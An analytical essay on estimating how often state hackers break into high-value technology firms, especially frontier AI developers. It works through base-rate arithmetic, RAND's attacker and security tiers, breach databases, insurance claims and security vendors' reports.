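# How often states break into high-value technology firms: estimating the base rate for frontier AI developers

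## What a base rate of state intrusion measures

Governments employ hackers to copy the secrets of private firms, such as aircraft designs, drug research and, more recently, the files that make up an artificial intelligence system. A *state intrusion* is unauthorised access to a firm's systems by people who work for a government or act on its direction. Firms need a rough idea of how often this happens to decide what to spend on defence, and regulators need it to judge whether the spending is enough. Both need to estimate the chance that a state breaks into a given high-value technology firm in a given year, and the chance that it gets what it came for.

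The usual starting point for a question like this is a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in a defined group over a defined period, before accounting for what is special about the case at hand. An insurer who knows only that a house has a thatched roof starts from how often thatched houses burn. The group of past cases is the *reference class*, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is chosen. An AI developer is a large company, a software firm and a holder of strategically valuable technology, and those three classes may have different rates. There is separate evidence on which firms an AI developer most resembles.

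The unit of exposure is the *firm-year*, one firm observed for one year. If researchers follow 100 chip designers for five years, they have 500 firm-years. If they find 25 intrusions, the rate is 0.05 per firm-year, or an average of one intrusion per firm every twenty years. A count of incidents is not a rate without a count of the firms observed. Different patterns of intrusion can also produce the same rate, since 25 firms with one intrusion each and five firms with five each both give 0.05. In the second case, the average is a poor guide for almost every firm in the group.

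### Four stages under one word

An intrusion has four stages. A state has *targeted* a firm once it decides it wants something there. It has *attempted* entry once its hackers send a deceptive email or probe a server. It has *gained a foothold* when they can log in or run commands somewhere inside the network, and it has *reached its objective* when they get what it wanted, for instance by copying valuable files out. People use "attack", "breach" and "compromise" loosely for any of these stages.

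The SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, is a good example of how much this matters. Sella Nevo, who led research on AI security at the think tank RAND, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service slipped a hidden entrance into a software update, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then picked out a little over 200 of those organisations, put further malware on their networks and directed each of those intrusions by hand. From some they copied emails, documents and security certificates, though outsiders still don't know exactly what they took. So one analyst can truthfully count 18,000 victims and another about 200, a ninety-fold difference. The number of organisations that lost what the Russians actually wanted is a third figure,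 which nobody has published. (The usual order of the stages also broke down here, since the hackers had a way in before they had chosen most of their targets.)

The rate of theft is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of success at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states make four serious attempts a year on a firm, that one attempt in ten gains a foothold, and that one foothold in three leads to the theft of the prized files. The firm then suffers 0.4 footholds and about 0.13 thefts a year. Using the foothold rate as the theft rate overstates thefts by a factor of three, and using the attempt rate overstates them by a factor of thirty.

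Some losses resemble state intrusions but fall outside the definition. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, through proxy services and subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers, and "likely with Chinese government awareness". But awareness is weaker than direction, and the companies were collecting the American models' answers rather than breaking in to copy the models. Counting such campaigns as break-ins would overstate the rate of state intrusion.

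### From a yearly rate to a probability over several years

A rate is an average number of events, and it can exceed one. A probability cannot. If intrusions arrive independently at a constant rate λ per firm-year, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt).

If λ = 0.1 a year and t = 5 years, the expected number of intrusions is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The expected number is higher because some firms are hit more than once. Over a single year, the same rate gives an expected 0.1 intrusions and a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one, so the distinction hardly matters for small rates and short periods. It matters a good deal at a rate of one intrusion a year, where the chance of at least one in the year is 63 per cent.

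The assumptions of a constant rate and independent intrusions do not fit state hacking especially well. A changing rate is easy enough to handle by replacing λt with the sum of the yearly rates. If a firm's technology becomes more attractive and its intrusion rate doubles each year from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the sum is 0.75 and the chance of at least one intrusion in the four years is 53 per cent. It is harder to account for intrusions that are not independent. The SolarWinds hack opened thousands of networks through one supplier, and hackers whom a firm has removed from its network may well come back.

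The same arithmetic applies across firms. If five developers each have an annual rate of 0.1 and the intrusions are independent, the chance that a state breaks into at least one of them within a year is 39 per cent. Small risks also compound quickly across people. Rodriguez and Harris open their interview with Nevo's example of a chief executive who lets 50 employees read the files of a leading AI model and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or a little over 36 per cent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two in three. The 98 per cent is Nevo's illustration, not a measurement.

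### The recorded rate and the true rate

No list of state intrusions is complete. An intrusion enters a dataset only after it has passed several filters, and the relation between what happened and what the dataset contains is an identity:

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability × disclosure probability × probability of correct attribution × probability of inclusion in the dataset.

*Detection probability* is the chance that anyone on the defending side discovers the intrusion within the period under study. *Disclosure probability* is the chance that a detected intrusion becomes publicly known. Investigators must then correctly attribute the intrusion to a state, rather than blaming a criminal gang or naming nobody. Finally, whoever compiles the dataset has to find the case and judge that it meets the criteria. The probability at each step applies only to cases that passed the earlier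 steps.

To illustrate the identity with invented values, suppose defenders detect half of all intrusions, 40 per cent of those become public, investigators correctly attribute 70 per cent of the public ones, and the dataset includes 80 per cent of those correctly attributed. The dataset then records 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112 of all intrusions, so the true rate is about nine times the recorded one. A recorded rate of 0.05 per firm-year would imply a true rate of about 0.45. By the formula above, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be 36 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the recorded rate were the true one.

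None of those four values looks extreme, yet together they produce a multiplier of nine. Lowering each by 0.1 raises the multiplier to about twenty, and raising each by 0.1 reduces it to under five. Modest disagreement about each filter therefore becomes a fourfold disagreement about the answer, so the methods for estimating the hidden share matter a great deal. The identity also corrects only for cases that a dataset misses. If compilers wrongly attribute criminal break-ins to states, those cases inflate the recorded rate, and an analyst has to subtract them before correcting for the missing ones.

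A single set of filter values for all intrusions is probably wrong, because the best hackers are the hardest to catch. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) warned that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically understate how often advanced methods are used. RAND argued that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, citing a study of how long secret software flaws survive. That evidence is related, but it doesn't measure how long intruders stay. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

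That testimony bears on disclosure rather than detection, since the experts could speak only of attacks that somebody already knew about. If "vast majority" means nine in ten, the disclosure probability for top-tier operations is 0.1 instead of the 0.4 in the example above. With the other values unchanged, their multiplier rises from nine to about 36. Public records will then overrepresent clumsier operations and make state hackers look less capable than they are.

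### Model weights

For AI developers, people worry most about the theft of *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, which is the expensive part. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, whereas running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, but RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

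A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer can watch what customers do through its own service and cut them off, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and the thief can remove the model's refusals with further training. Rodriguez put to Nevo the objection that a stolen model soon becomes obsolete. Nevo answered that this depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries, the advantage fades, though it might still be worth years. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

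Nobody can recall a copied file, so one successful theft may do most of the damage, and the probability of at least one theft matters more than the average number. Thefts of weights are fairly easy to count because the weights are a discrete file, terabytes in size for a leading model, which someone either copied or did not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that losses of research ideas are much harder to count. An important training method can leak in a conversation or from a glance at a screen, with no break-in, so a developer could have a low rate of weight theft and still lose much of its advantage in ways that no intrusion dataset covers. A leaked method is worth little, however, to a thief who lacks the computing power and engineers to use it, while stolen weights give a usable model at once.

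### RAND's tiers of attacker and defender

Much of the discussion of AI security uses terms from RAND's 2024 work, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. RAND sorts hacking operations into five tiers of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and defines five corresponding *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should be able to stop most operations in the tier with the same number. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

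| Attacker tier | Kind of operation | Rough scale | Budget, up to | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
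| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The tiers describe what attackers can do and give no frequencies per firm. The closest is a remark in the definition of OC4 that the top cyber-capable nations can run such operations more than 100 times a year, but that is a state's capacity against all its targets worldwide. If a state ran 150 operations in a year across 10,000 organisations, each would face an average of 0.015 operations a year. If it targeted only 300 organisations, each would face an average of 0.5. RAND gives no figure for the number of targets and did not need one for its purpose.

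RAND also had experts score the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5. Each score represents the rough likelihood that a *single* operation using that method would succeed against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. RAND notes that many attempts make a success more likely overall. Turning these scores into a rate would require the number of attempts per year, which is missing, and a correction for firms with better defences than average. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. Some thought the measures at SL3 would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

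The same caution applies to news about the leading developers' security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but the company's own position is fairly close to the reviewers'. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws as outside the scope of its current protections, and it adds that no frontier developer meets that standard. If all this is right, a determined OC4 operation against either company would probably succeed, but security levels don't measure how many such operations there have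 been.

The tiers may also be going out of date, because RAND defined them by headcount and budget, and AI tools now do part of the work that the headcount stood for. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes attackers who work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop, the report also concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. That is a strong conclusion to draw from cases that one company caught on its own service. But if it is even partly right, a team of ten may now be able to do some of what RAND in 2024 expected only from a hundred people, and SL3 protection may no longer stop a team of ten, as RAND designed it to.

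## Breach databases and cyber insurance losses

Most large breach databases grew out of consumer protection or insurance, and few identify espionage. Each database's usefulness for studying state hackers depends mostly on how incidents get into it.

### Notification laws and personal data

Every US state has a law requiring organisations to report certain breaches, triggered by the exposure of personal information. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules in 54 US states and territories as of 2021. Seventeen did not require a breached company to notify the attorney general, 14 required notice of any reportable breach, and 19 required it only above a threshold of 250, 500 or 1,000 affected residents. By June 2023, 17 state attorneys general were publishing the reports they received.

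Suppose hackers copy a chip design, or the weights of an AI model, and touch nothing else. The number of affected residents is zero, so these laws don't oblige the company to tell anyone. If the hackers also take the payroll file, the company may have to notify, and the attorney general's list will then show a breach of employee data with no mention of the design. Some espionage does reach the lists this way, but nobody can pick it out. (Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock markets have also had to tell investors about cyber incidents they judge to be material. That could cover a stolen design, but it leaves out private companies.)

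The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US consumer group, gathers state notices and other reports into a single chronology. One breach can trigger notices in many states, so the number of entries overstates the number of breaches. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026), in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, extracted 84,631 reports for 2008 to 2021 and found 38,424 separate breaches after removing duplicates. The chronology gave no number of exposed records for 15,732 of those, and they also had to add 730 health-sector breaches from a federal list. The chronology has these gaps even for personal data, which it exists to track, so its lack of entries on stolen designs is no evidence that few were stolen.

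Databases like this one also grow for reasons unrelated to hacking. Earlier studies disagree about whether breaches have become more frequent, and Avanzi and colleagues suspect this is partly because data collection changed: states introduced their laws at different times, the press took more interest, and compilers added sources. All of these changes can raise the *reporting propensity*, the share of a period's breaches that companies report.

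To get around this, they used only lists from eight states' attorneys general and added an estimate of breaches that companies had not yet reported. In all eight states, the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. The delay between a breach and its report also grew. They assumed, but did not measure, that the likelihood of a breach being reported stayed steady within each state, and states regularly amend their laws. I would still trust this trend over a rising total in a mixed database. But it is a trend in personal-data breaches, and the number of intrusions by national governments may have changed differently over time.

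### Advisen's loss data

Much academic work on cyber losses uses a database from Advisen, which sells data to the insurance industry. Advisen collects incidents from news media, regulators, state notification sites and other vendors. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang et al., 2022) analyses 132,126 of its events from 2008 to 2020, of which 83 per cent were in the United States and about 3 per cent in Asia. This large gap is probably due more to American disclosure rules and English-language sources than to where hackers operate.

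Advisen sorts events into 16 categories, none of which is espionage. A stolen design could go under "Data – Malicious Breach", which covers "digital assets" as well as personal information. An analyst would have to review the individual cases to separate espionage from ordinary theft.

The events affected 49,496 organisations, an average of 2.7 events each over 13 years, or about 0.2 a year. This average is not a rate per firm-year, because the database includes only organisations that have had an event, so the denominator omits firms with no recorded event.

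Recent years are also incomplete, because events take time to surface. An earlier study by Eling and colleagues allowed for reporting delay in Advisen's data, but Avanzi and colleagues object that its published model doesn't show how, so readers can't tell whether it handles delays that change over time.

### Verizon's breach reports

The most useful general collection for questions about spying comes from the telecoms company Verizon, whose coders record who was behind a breach and why. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) covers 31,861 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which 22,625 were breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces, national cyber agencies and insurers, send in anonymised data.

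Verizon's team codes each case using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which has fields for the actor, the action, the asset and the attribute harmed (the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data). If a state's hackers use a stolen password to copy blueprints from a server, the coders enter an external, state-affiliated actor with an espionage motive, a hacking action, a server and a loss of confidentiality. They call a case a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, so a foothold without confirmed theft counts only as an incident. A breach in this sense is more than a foothold but may fall short of the intruders' objective, because the data they got may not be what they came for.

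| Group of victims | Breaches | Espionage a motive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,625 | 13% |
| Information (includes software and telecoms) | 1,099 | 16% |
| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 15% |
| Professional services (includes scientific research) | 2,558 | 5% |
| Utilities | 597 | 71% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 2,855 | 36% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6,060 | 27% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 718 | 11% |
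| Northern America | 8,426 | 3% |

In utilities, espionage (71 per cent) and financial gain (36 per cent) add up to more than 100 per cent because a breach can have more than one motive. Espionage is also not quite the same as state intrusion, since it includes employees taking secrets to a competitor, and state hackers sometimes steal money. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 28 per cent of state-sponsored actors in the 2025 edition had a financial motive. The people who code the breaches can also attribute them to the wrong party.

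A software company that trains AI models would probably fall under Information. Sixteen per cent of 1,099 is about 176 espionage breaches in a year. That is probably too high, because Verizon calculates its percentages only from breaches with a known motive, which make up 18,175 of the 22,625 in the whole dataset. Many of the others are presumably staff mistakes, which have no motive.

The regional figures give a rough estimate of the error. Multiplying each region's espionage share by all of its breaches gives a total of about 3,000 espionage breaches. The worldwide total is only about 2,360, which is 13 per cent of the 18,175 breaches with a known motive. The shortcut therefore overstates the total by at least a quarter. If the overstatement in Information is similar, the 176 should be nearer 140.

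Neither number gives a yearly rate, because nobody knows how many firms the contributors could observe. The 176 breaches would mean a rate of 0.018 per firm-year if they could observe 10,000 Information firms, but 0.0018 if they could observe 100,000. Both denominators are made up, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them. The analysis also can't be limited to large companies, because Verizon knew the victim's size in only 261 of the 1,099 cases. Of those 261 victims, 59 were large, which Verizon defines as having more than 1,000 employees.

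Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the DBIR, warns against treating the share of breaches that involve a type of attack as an organisation's chance of suffering that attack. Ransomware (malware that locks up data for ransom) appeared in 48 per cent of breaches, but that figure describes only organisations whose breaches succeeded, came to light and reached a contributor to the report. Similarly, the 16 per cent is the share of recorded breaches with a known motive that involved espionage, which is very different from the chance that a given firm suffers an espionage breach.

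### How far the contributors drive the espionage share

Even as a share, the 16 per cent may reflect who sends Verizon data as much as what states do. One test is to compare editions. In manufacturing, the share rose from 3 per cent in the 2024 edition to 20 per cent in 2025, according to the trade publication TechInformed, and then fell to 15 per cent in 2026. Sampling error can't explain the rise, given that the 2025 edition had 1,607 manufacturing breaches, and states' interest in manufacturers is unlikely to have grown nearly sevenfold within a year.

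The later fall in espionage's share of manufacturing breaches is misleading for a different reason, which is that the number of espionage breaches seems to have risen. Twenty per cent of 1,607 is about 320 breaches, and 15 per cent of 2,713 is about 410, though both counts are rough for the reason given above. The share fell because other breaches, mostly ransomware, grew faster, so reading it as a measure of state activity would get the direction wrong.

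Over the same period, the whole dataset grew from 12,195 breaches in the 2025 edition (Verizon, 2025) to 22,625 a year later. Verizon credits new contributors and a greater ability to collect cases in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups' activity. A single espionage campaign against a widely used product can have hundreds of victims, so the espionage share of a sector's breaches may depend on which campaigns the team happened to collect. That might be why espionage was a motive in 71 per cent of utility breaches but only 1 per cent of those in mining, oil and gas, which states also have reasons to spy on. The mining, oil and gas figure is based on only 70 breaches, though, so chance could account for some of the gap.

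The espionage share varies even more by region, from 3 per cent in Northern America to 36 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. Verizon attributes the Asian figure partly to its contributor base and partly to geopolitics. Its contributors include the national cyber agencies of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as well as firms that negotiate and pay ransoms, and these will naturally see different kinds of case. The global figure therefore depends on how much of the data comes from each region. If a dataset were 80 per cent Northern American and 20 per cent from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the regional shares above would give an overall espionage share of 7.8 per cent. With a 40–60 split, it would be 17.4 per cent, without any change in what hackers did in either region.

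I think the figures for small organisations are the most telling. Verizon counts more than 7,000 breaches at organisations known to have no more than 1,000 employees, and it gives the motive as financial in 100 per cent of them. States certainly break into small defence suppliers and software firms. Espionage is probably missing from the figures because sources on ransomware usually record the victim's size and sources on espionage usually don't, so selecting by size excludes nearly all the espionage cases.

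This evidence doesn't show how much of the 16 per cent is real espionage and how much reflects how the data were collected. The figure also changes by a factor of five depending on which row is used. A Californian AI developer belongs both to Information, at 16 per cent, and to Northern America, at 3 per cent, and Verizon doesn't publish a figure for the two combined. If the coders treated it as a research company, it would fall under professional services, at 5 per cent. The DBIR is good evidence that spying on information firms is common enough for investigators to record well over a hundred cases a year, but I wouldn't use the percentage to support a stronger claim.

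### Trackers of state operations

Academics and think tanks have built other datasets by searching directly for state operations and leaving out ordinary crime. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, tracks publicly known operations that it believes states sponsored. A consortium of European researchers runs the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), which covers incidents with a political dimension and codes them in more detail, including who attributed them and on what basis. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute Data, which political scientists compiled to study conflict, covers incidents between pairs of rival states.

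All three include espionage, so they complement the notification lists. However, they depend on public reports and therefore miss thefts that companies discover but don't disclose. The dyadic data also exclude, by design, spying between countries that are not rivals. An entry often covers a whole campaign; the SolarWinds operation, for example, might be a single entry despite its thousands of victims. A tracker can therefore give a minimum number of known operations against an industry, but counting the firms involved requires reading the underlying reports.

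### What insurance claims can show

Unlike breach databases, insurers have a full list of the firms they track. If 50,000 firms each hold a cyber policy for a year and 1,000 of them make a claim, the rate is 0.02 claims per firm-year, and the denominator includes the 49,000 firms that made no claim. For state espionage, the difficulty is counting the incidents that belong in the numerator.

A typical cyber policy covers investigators and lawyers, customer notification, data restoration, income lost while systems are down, and often ransoms and lawsuits. It usually doesn't cover the lost value of a stolen trade secret. That loss is hard to insure because the owner still has the design, the harm may come years later from a rival's product, and the insurer and the firm would struggle to agree on what the secret was worth. A firm that finds a spy in its network may still claim for the investigation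 if the bill exceeds the deductible, but the insurer will record the cost of the investigation, not the loss of the design. Large technology companies can also afford high deductibles or carry the risk themselves, so the firms most relevant to this estimate may be the least visible in claims data.

Exclusions for state attacks are a further complication, though they are narrower than their name suggests. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, starting at the end of March 2023. At a minimum, insurers had to exclude war and attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The quiet theft of one company's files would not normally meet that test, although individual policies can exclude more.

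The exclusions also give a policyholder a reason not to name a foreign government. The drugmaker Merck spent years in court over losses from NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that Western governments blamed on Russia, because its property insurers argued that a war exclusion applied. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, but a firm that expects a similar argument still has little to gain from telling its insurer that a state was responsible, so claims files are a poor source on who carried out an attack.

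Published loss studies have the same gap. Insurers' claims reports tend to focus on ransomware, email fraud and diverted payments. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, has used Advisen's records to estimate how often firms of different sizes suffer a cyber loss and how large the losses are. The estimates help compare ordinary cyber risk between large and small firms, but the underlying data won't include a theft that produced no public loss. Verizon has announced a 2026 study based on real insurance claims, which also covers what breaches cost rather than who carried them out.

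Shevchenko and colleagues found a recorded loss for only 3.5 per cent of Advisen's events. Among malicious data breaches with a recorded loss, the median was $0.5 million and the mean $22 million, because a few very large cases dominate the total. An average from such data would be an unreliable estimate of what the next breach will cost, and the difficulty of valuing a stolen design would add further uncertainty.

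Claims can still set a rough upper limit on how often firms discover state intrusions that are expensive to investigate. In the invented example above, policyholders made 0.02 claims per firm-year for all causes combined. If every policyholder that found a state intruder and paid a large investigation bill filed a claim, there were at most 0.02 such discoveries per firm-year among those policyholders. The limit does not cover intrusions that nobody noticed, and it would be of little use for estimating the rate at an AI developer if most of the policyholders were dentists and small manufacturers.

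## Security vendor telemetry and attack notifications

Security companies know of many intrusions that no insurer or regulator hears about. They investigate break-ins for clients, collect data from the software on customers' machines, and warn account holders whom a government seems to be targeting. People often quote figures from these activities side by side, although each activity counts something different.

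| Source | One unit of the count | Usual stage | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-response caseload | An investigation, or a group of attackers that turned up in one or more investigations | Foothold or later | Firms that noticed nothing, used their own investigators or hired a competitor |
| Product telemetry | An event on a machine, such as a blocked file or an odd login | Attempt | Firms with other products, and devices that can't run the software |
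| Attack notifications | A warning to a customer or account holder | Targeted or attempted | Users of other platforms, and targets of attacks that the platform didn't recognise |

### Investigators' caseloads

Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns, publishes the best-known caseload. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the *threat clusters* in those investigations, up from 8 per cent in 2024, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. The other 43 per cent presumably had different motives, or motives that Mandiant could not establish.

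A threat cluster is activity that investigators believe to be one actor's work. A group that broke into 40 companies counts the same as a group that broke into one, so the 16 per cent is a share of attackers, not of intrusions or victims. These counts differ most when hackers reach their victims through a supplier. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 2026) described a state group that used an AI agent system to speed up a compromise involving ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The group then abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers' systems. It would probably be one cluster in a count like Mandiant's, however many customers it reached.

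Mandiant's industry figures count investigations instead. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm (Kutscher, 2026), reports that high tech was the most investigated sector, with 17 per cent of the total against 14.6 per cent for finance, which had led in the two previous years. These investigations include ordinary crime, and multiplying the 17 per cent by the 16 per cent would not isolate the espionage cases, because the two percentages are shares of different things.

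Like Verizon's shares, these percentages are not rates, and ranking sectors by them can give the wrong order. Suppose Mandiant ran 1,000 investigations, 170 at high-tech firms and 146 at financial firms, and that 20,000 high-tech firms and 5,000 financial firms would have hired Mandiant if they had found an intruder. The rates would be 0.0085 and 0.029 per firm-year, so financial firms would have suffered more than three times as many intrusions per firm despite their smaller share of the caseload. The numbers of firms are invented, and Mandiant itself probably could not supply the real ones, because nobody keeps a list of the companies that would hire a particular investigator.

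The doubling of the espionage share is harder to dismiss, because Mandiant probably did find more espionage clusters in 2025. If their number had stayed level, the total number of clusters would have had to halve, which seems unlikely. But Mandiant may have found more because it knew better where to look. Once investigators can recognise a piece of malware, other companies search for it too, and intrusions from several years can be discovered in a single year.

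The figures also vary a good deal by investigator. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes 4 per cent of attacks with a known motive to espionage alone, and at least 52 per cent to financial gain. The espionage figure is lower than Mandiant's 16 per cent partly because Microsoft counts attacks rather than attackers, and presumably also because the two firms have different clients.

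Mandiant also reports that 52 per cent of victims in 2025 discovered the intrusion themselves, 34 per cent learned of it from an outside body, and 14 per cent learned of it from the attackers, who were typically demanding money. The 52 per cent is not the probability that a firm detects an intrusion, because the caseload excludes firms that never found out.

Outsiders probably alert a larger share of espionage victims than the 34 per cent they alert across all cases, because spies, unlike ransomware attackers, don't announce themselves. In ransomware cases, attackers revealed the breach 44 per cent of the time and outsiders only 15 per cent. Since attackers revealed 14 per cent of all breaches, ransomware can't have made up more than about 32 per cent of cases (14 ÷ 44). Outsiders were therefore responsible for between 34 and 43 per cent of discoveries in the remaining cases. Many firms would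 have taken longer to discover the breach, and perhaps never would have, if nobody had contacted them.

### How long intruders stay

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days, the same as for North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a *backdoor* (malware that gives hackers a way back in), averaged 393 days. The BRICKSTORM figure is a mean, which a few very long intrusions could have raised, so it isn't directly comparable with the 122-day median.

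Google's researchers link BRICKSTORM to suspected Chinese spies, who have used it against technology firms, law firms and others. According to Kutscher, they install it on network appliances, including the gateways that staff use to connect from home. It lasts so long there because most of these appliances can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers, and they have little storage for preserving evidence. The backdoor also routinely survives reboots and attempts to remove it.

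Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. If they find an intruder on day 393, the oldest log dates from day 303, and investigators may never learn how the hackers got in or what they took in the first ten months. Some hackers can copy passwords and other data passing through the appliance, so they could reach their objective without touching the file servers where an investigator would look for signs of theft. Counts of confirmed thefts will miss some of these cases. The counts could also be too high, because Mandiant points out that a company without evidence may have to assume the worst and disclose a theft that never happened.

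These dwell times cover only intrusions that were discovered. If one spy is caught after 100 days and another is still inside, the recorded median is 100 days. Analysts can use dwell times to adjust a count for intrusions that nobody has found yet, but only by assuming something about the spies who are never found. Long dwell times also mean that a rise in one year's caseload can reflect what hackers did the year before. For example, an intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 after 393 days had begun in 2024 or earlier.

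### Telemetry from security products

Telemetry produces the largest numbers in the field. Microsoft (2026) says in its *Digital Defense Report* that it processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day, screens 5.2 billion emails and blocks about 4.7 million new malware files. None of these figures counts intrusions. A blocked file is a failed attempt, and one phishing campaign can generate millions of emails. A spy who logs in with a stolen password may generate only a single login record that looks normal.

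Security products also catch mostly ordinary crime. Microsoft (2025) found that 58 per cent of infections of containers, which are small packages of software that run in the cloud, involved hackers using a customer's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Another 21 per cent involved stolen credentials, which could interest a spy or a thief. Incidents against customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud rose by 26 per cent from the first 100 days of 2025 to the next 100. More attacks, more customers or better detection rules could explain the rise.

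Unlike a caseload, telemetry comes from a known set of customers, so a vendor could calculate the rate of confirmed state intrusions among them. That rate would be too low, because the product would miss hackers it didn't recognise and any activity on an appliance infected with BRICKSTORM. But a published rate for large technology firms would be more useful for estimating the base rate than daily totals are.

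### Warnings from Microsoft, Google and Apple

Large platforms warn customers of suspected government attacks. Microsoft notifies organisations and individual account holders when it sees state hackers target or compromise them (Microsoft, 2021). Because these notices cover both attempted and successful attacks, their total doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. In July 2019, BetaNews' *Microsoft warns thousands that they are victims of state-sponsored hacking* reported that the company had notified nearly 10,000 customers in a year. About 84 per cent of the attacks were on enterprise customers and the rest on personal email accounts.

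Microsoft gave a more informative breakdown in October 2021 for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation. Between July and mid-October it had told 609 customers about 22,868 attacks, or roughly 38 each, with a success rate in the low single digits. If each attack had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 38 attacks on each customer would compromise more than half of them. The actual share was probably far lower, since Microsoft believed that up to 14 of the more than 140 resellers and technology service providers the group had targeted since May had been compromised, or about 10 per cent. Repeated attacks on one customer are evidently not independent, so a success rate per attack can't be converted into a rate per firm without knowing how the attacks are related.

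In Microsoft's 2025 report, IT organisations received 26 per cent of notifications, research and academia 14 per cent, government 12 per cent and the defence industry 3 per cent. An AI developer could belong to either of the top two groups. However, hackers often break into IT companies to reach the companies' customers, which is how Microsoft explains Iran's interest in the sector. Microsoft also says that only a minority of state attacks sought proprietary information for economic advantage. The 26 per cent therefore includes many firms whose own technology was of little interest to the attackers.

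A firm's location may matter as much as what it does, and a worldwide average would hide the differences between countries. Microsoft's sample of state activity by country lists 623 events in the United States and 603 in Israel, which has about a thirtieth of the US population. Iran directed 64 per cent of its recorded activity at Israel and 6 per cent at the United States, whereas China directed 35 per cent of its recorded activity at the United States.

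Google warns users when it identifies them as targets of government-backed attacks on their accounts. A warning doesn't mean that the attackers got in. Google sends warnings in batches so that attackers can't work out how it detected them. In October 2021 it said it had sent more than 50,000 so far that year, about a third more than by the same point in 2020. Apple warns users it believes have been individually targeted with *mercenary spyware*, phone-hacking tools that private companies sell mainly to governments. It says it has notified users in more than 150 countries since 2021, but that figure is a poor guide to the number of people and can't be used to estimate the number of firms.

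Attack notifications are good evidence of whom states are trying to hack, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed. If ten engineers at an AI developer get warnings about their personal email, the platform's count of warnings rises by ten, though nobody may have entered the developer's network. The developer won't know about the warnings unless the engineers mention them. If hackers instead get in through a flaw in one of the developer's servers, there may be no warning at all.

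### A campaign with visible failures

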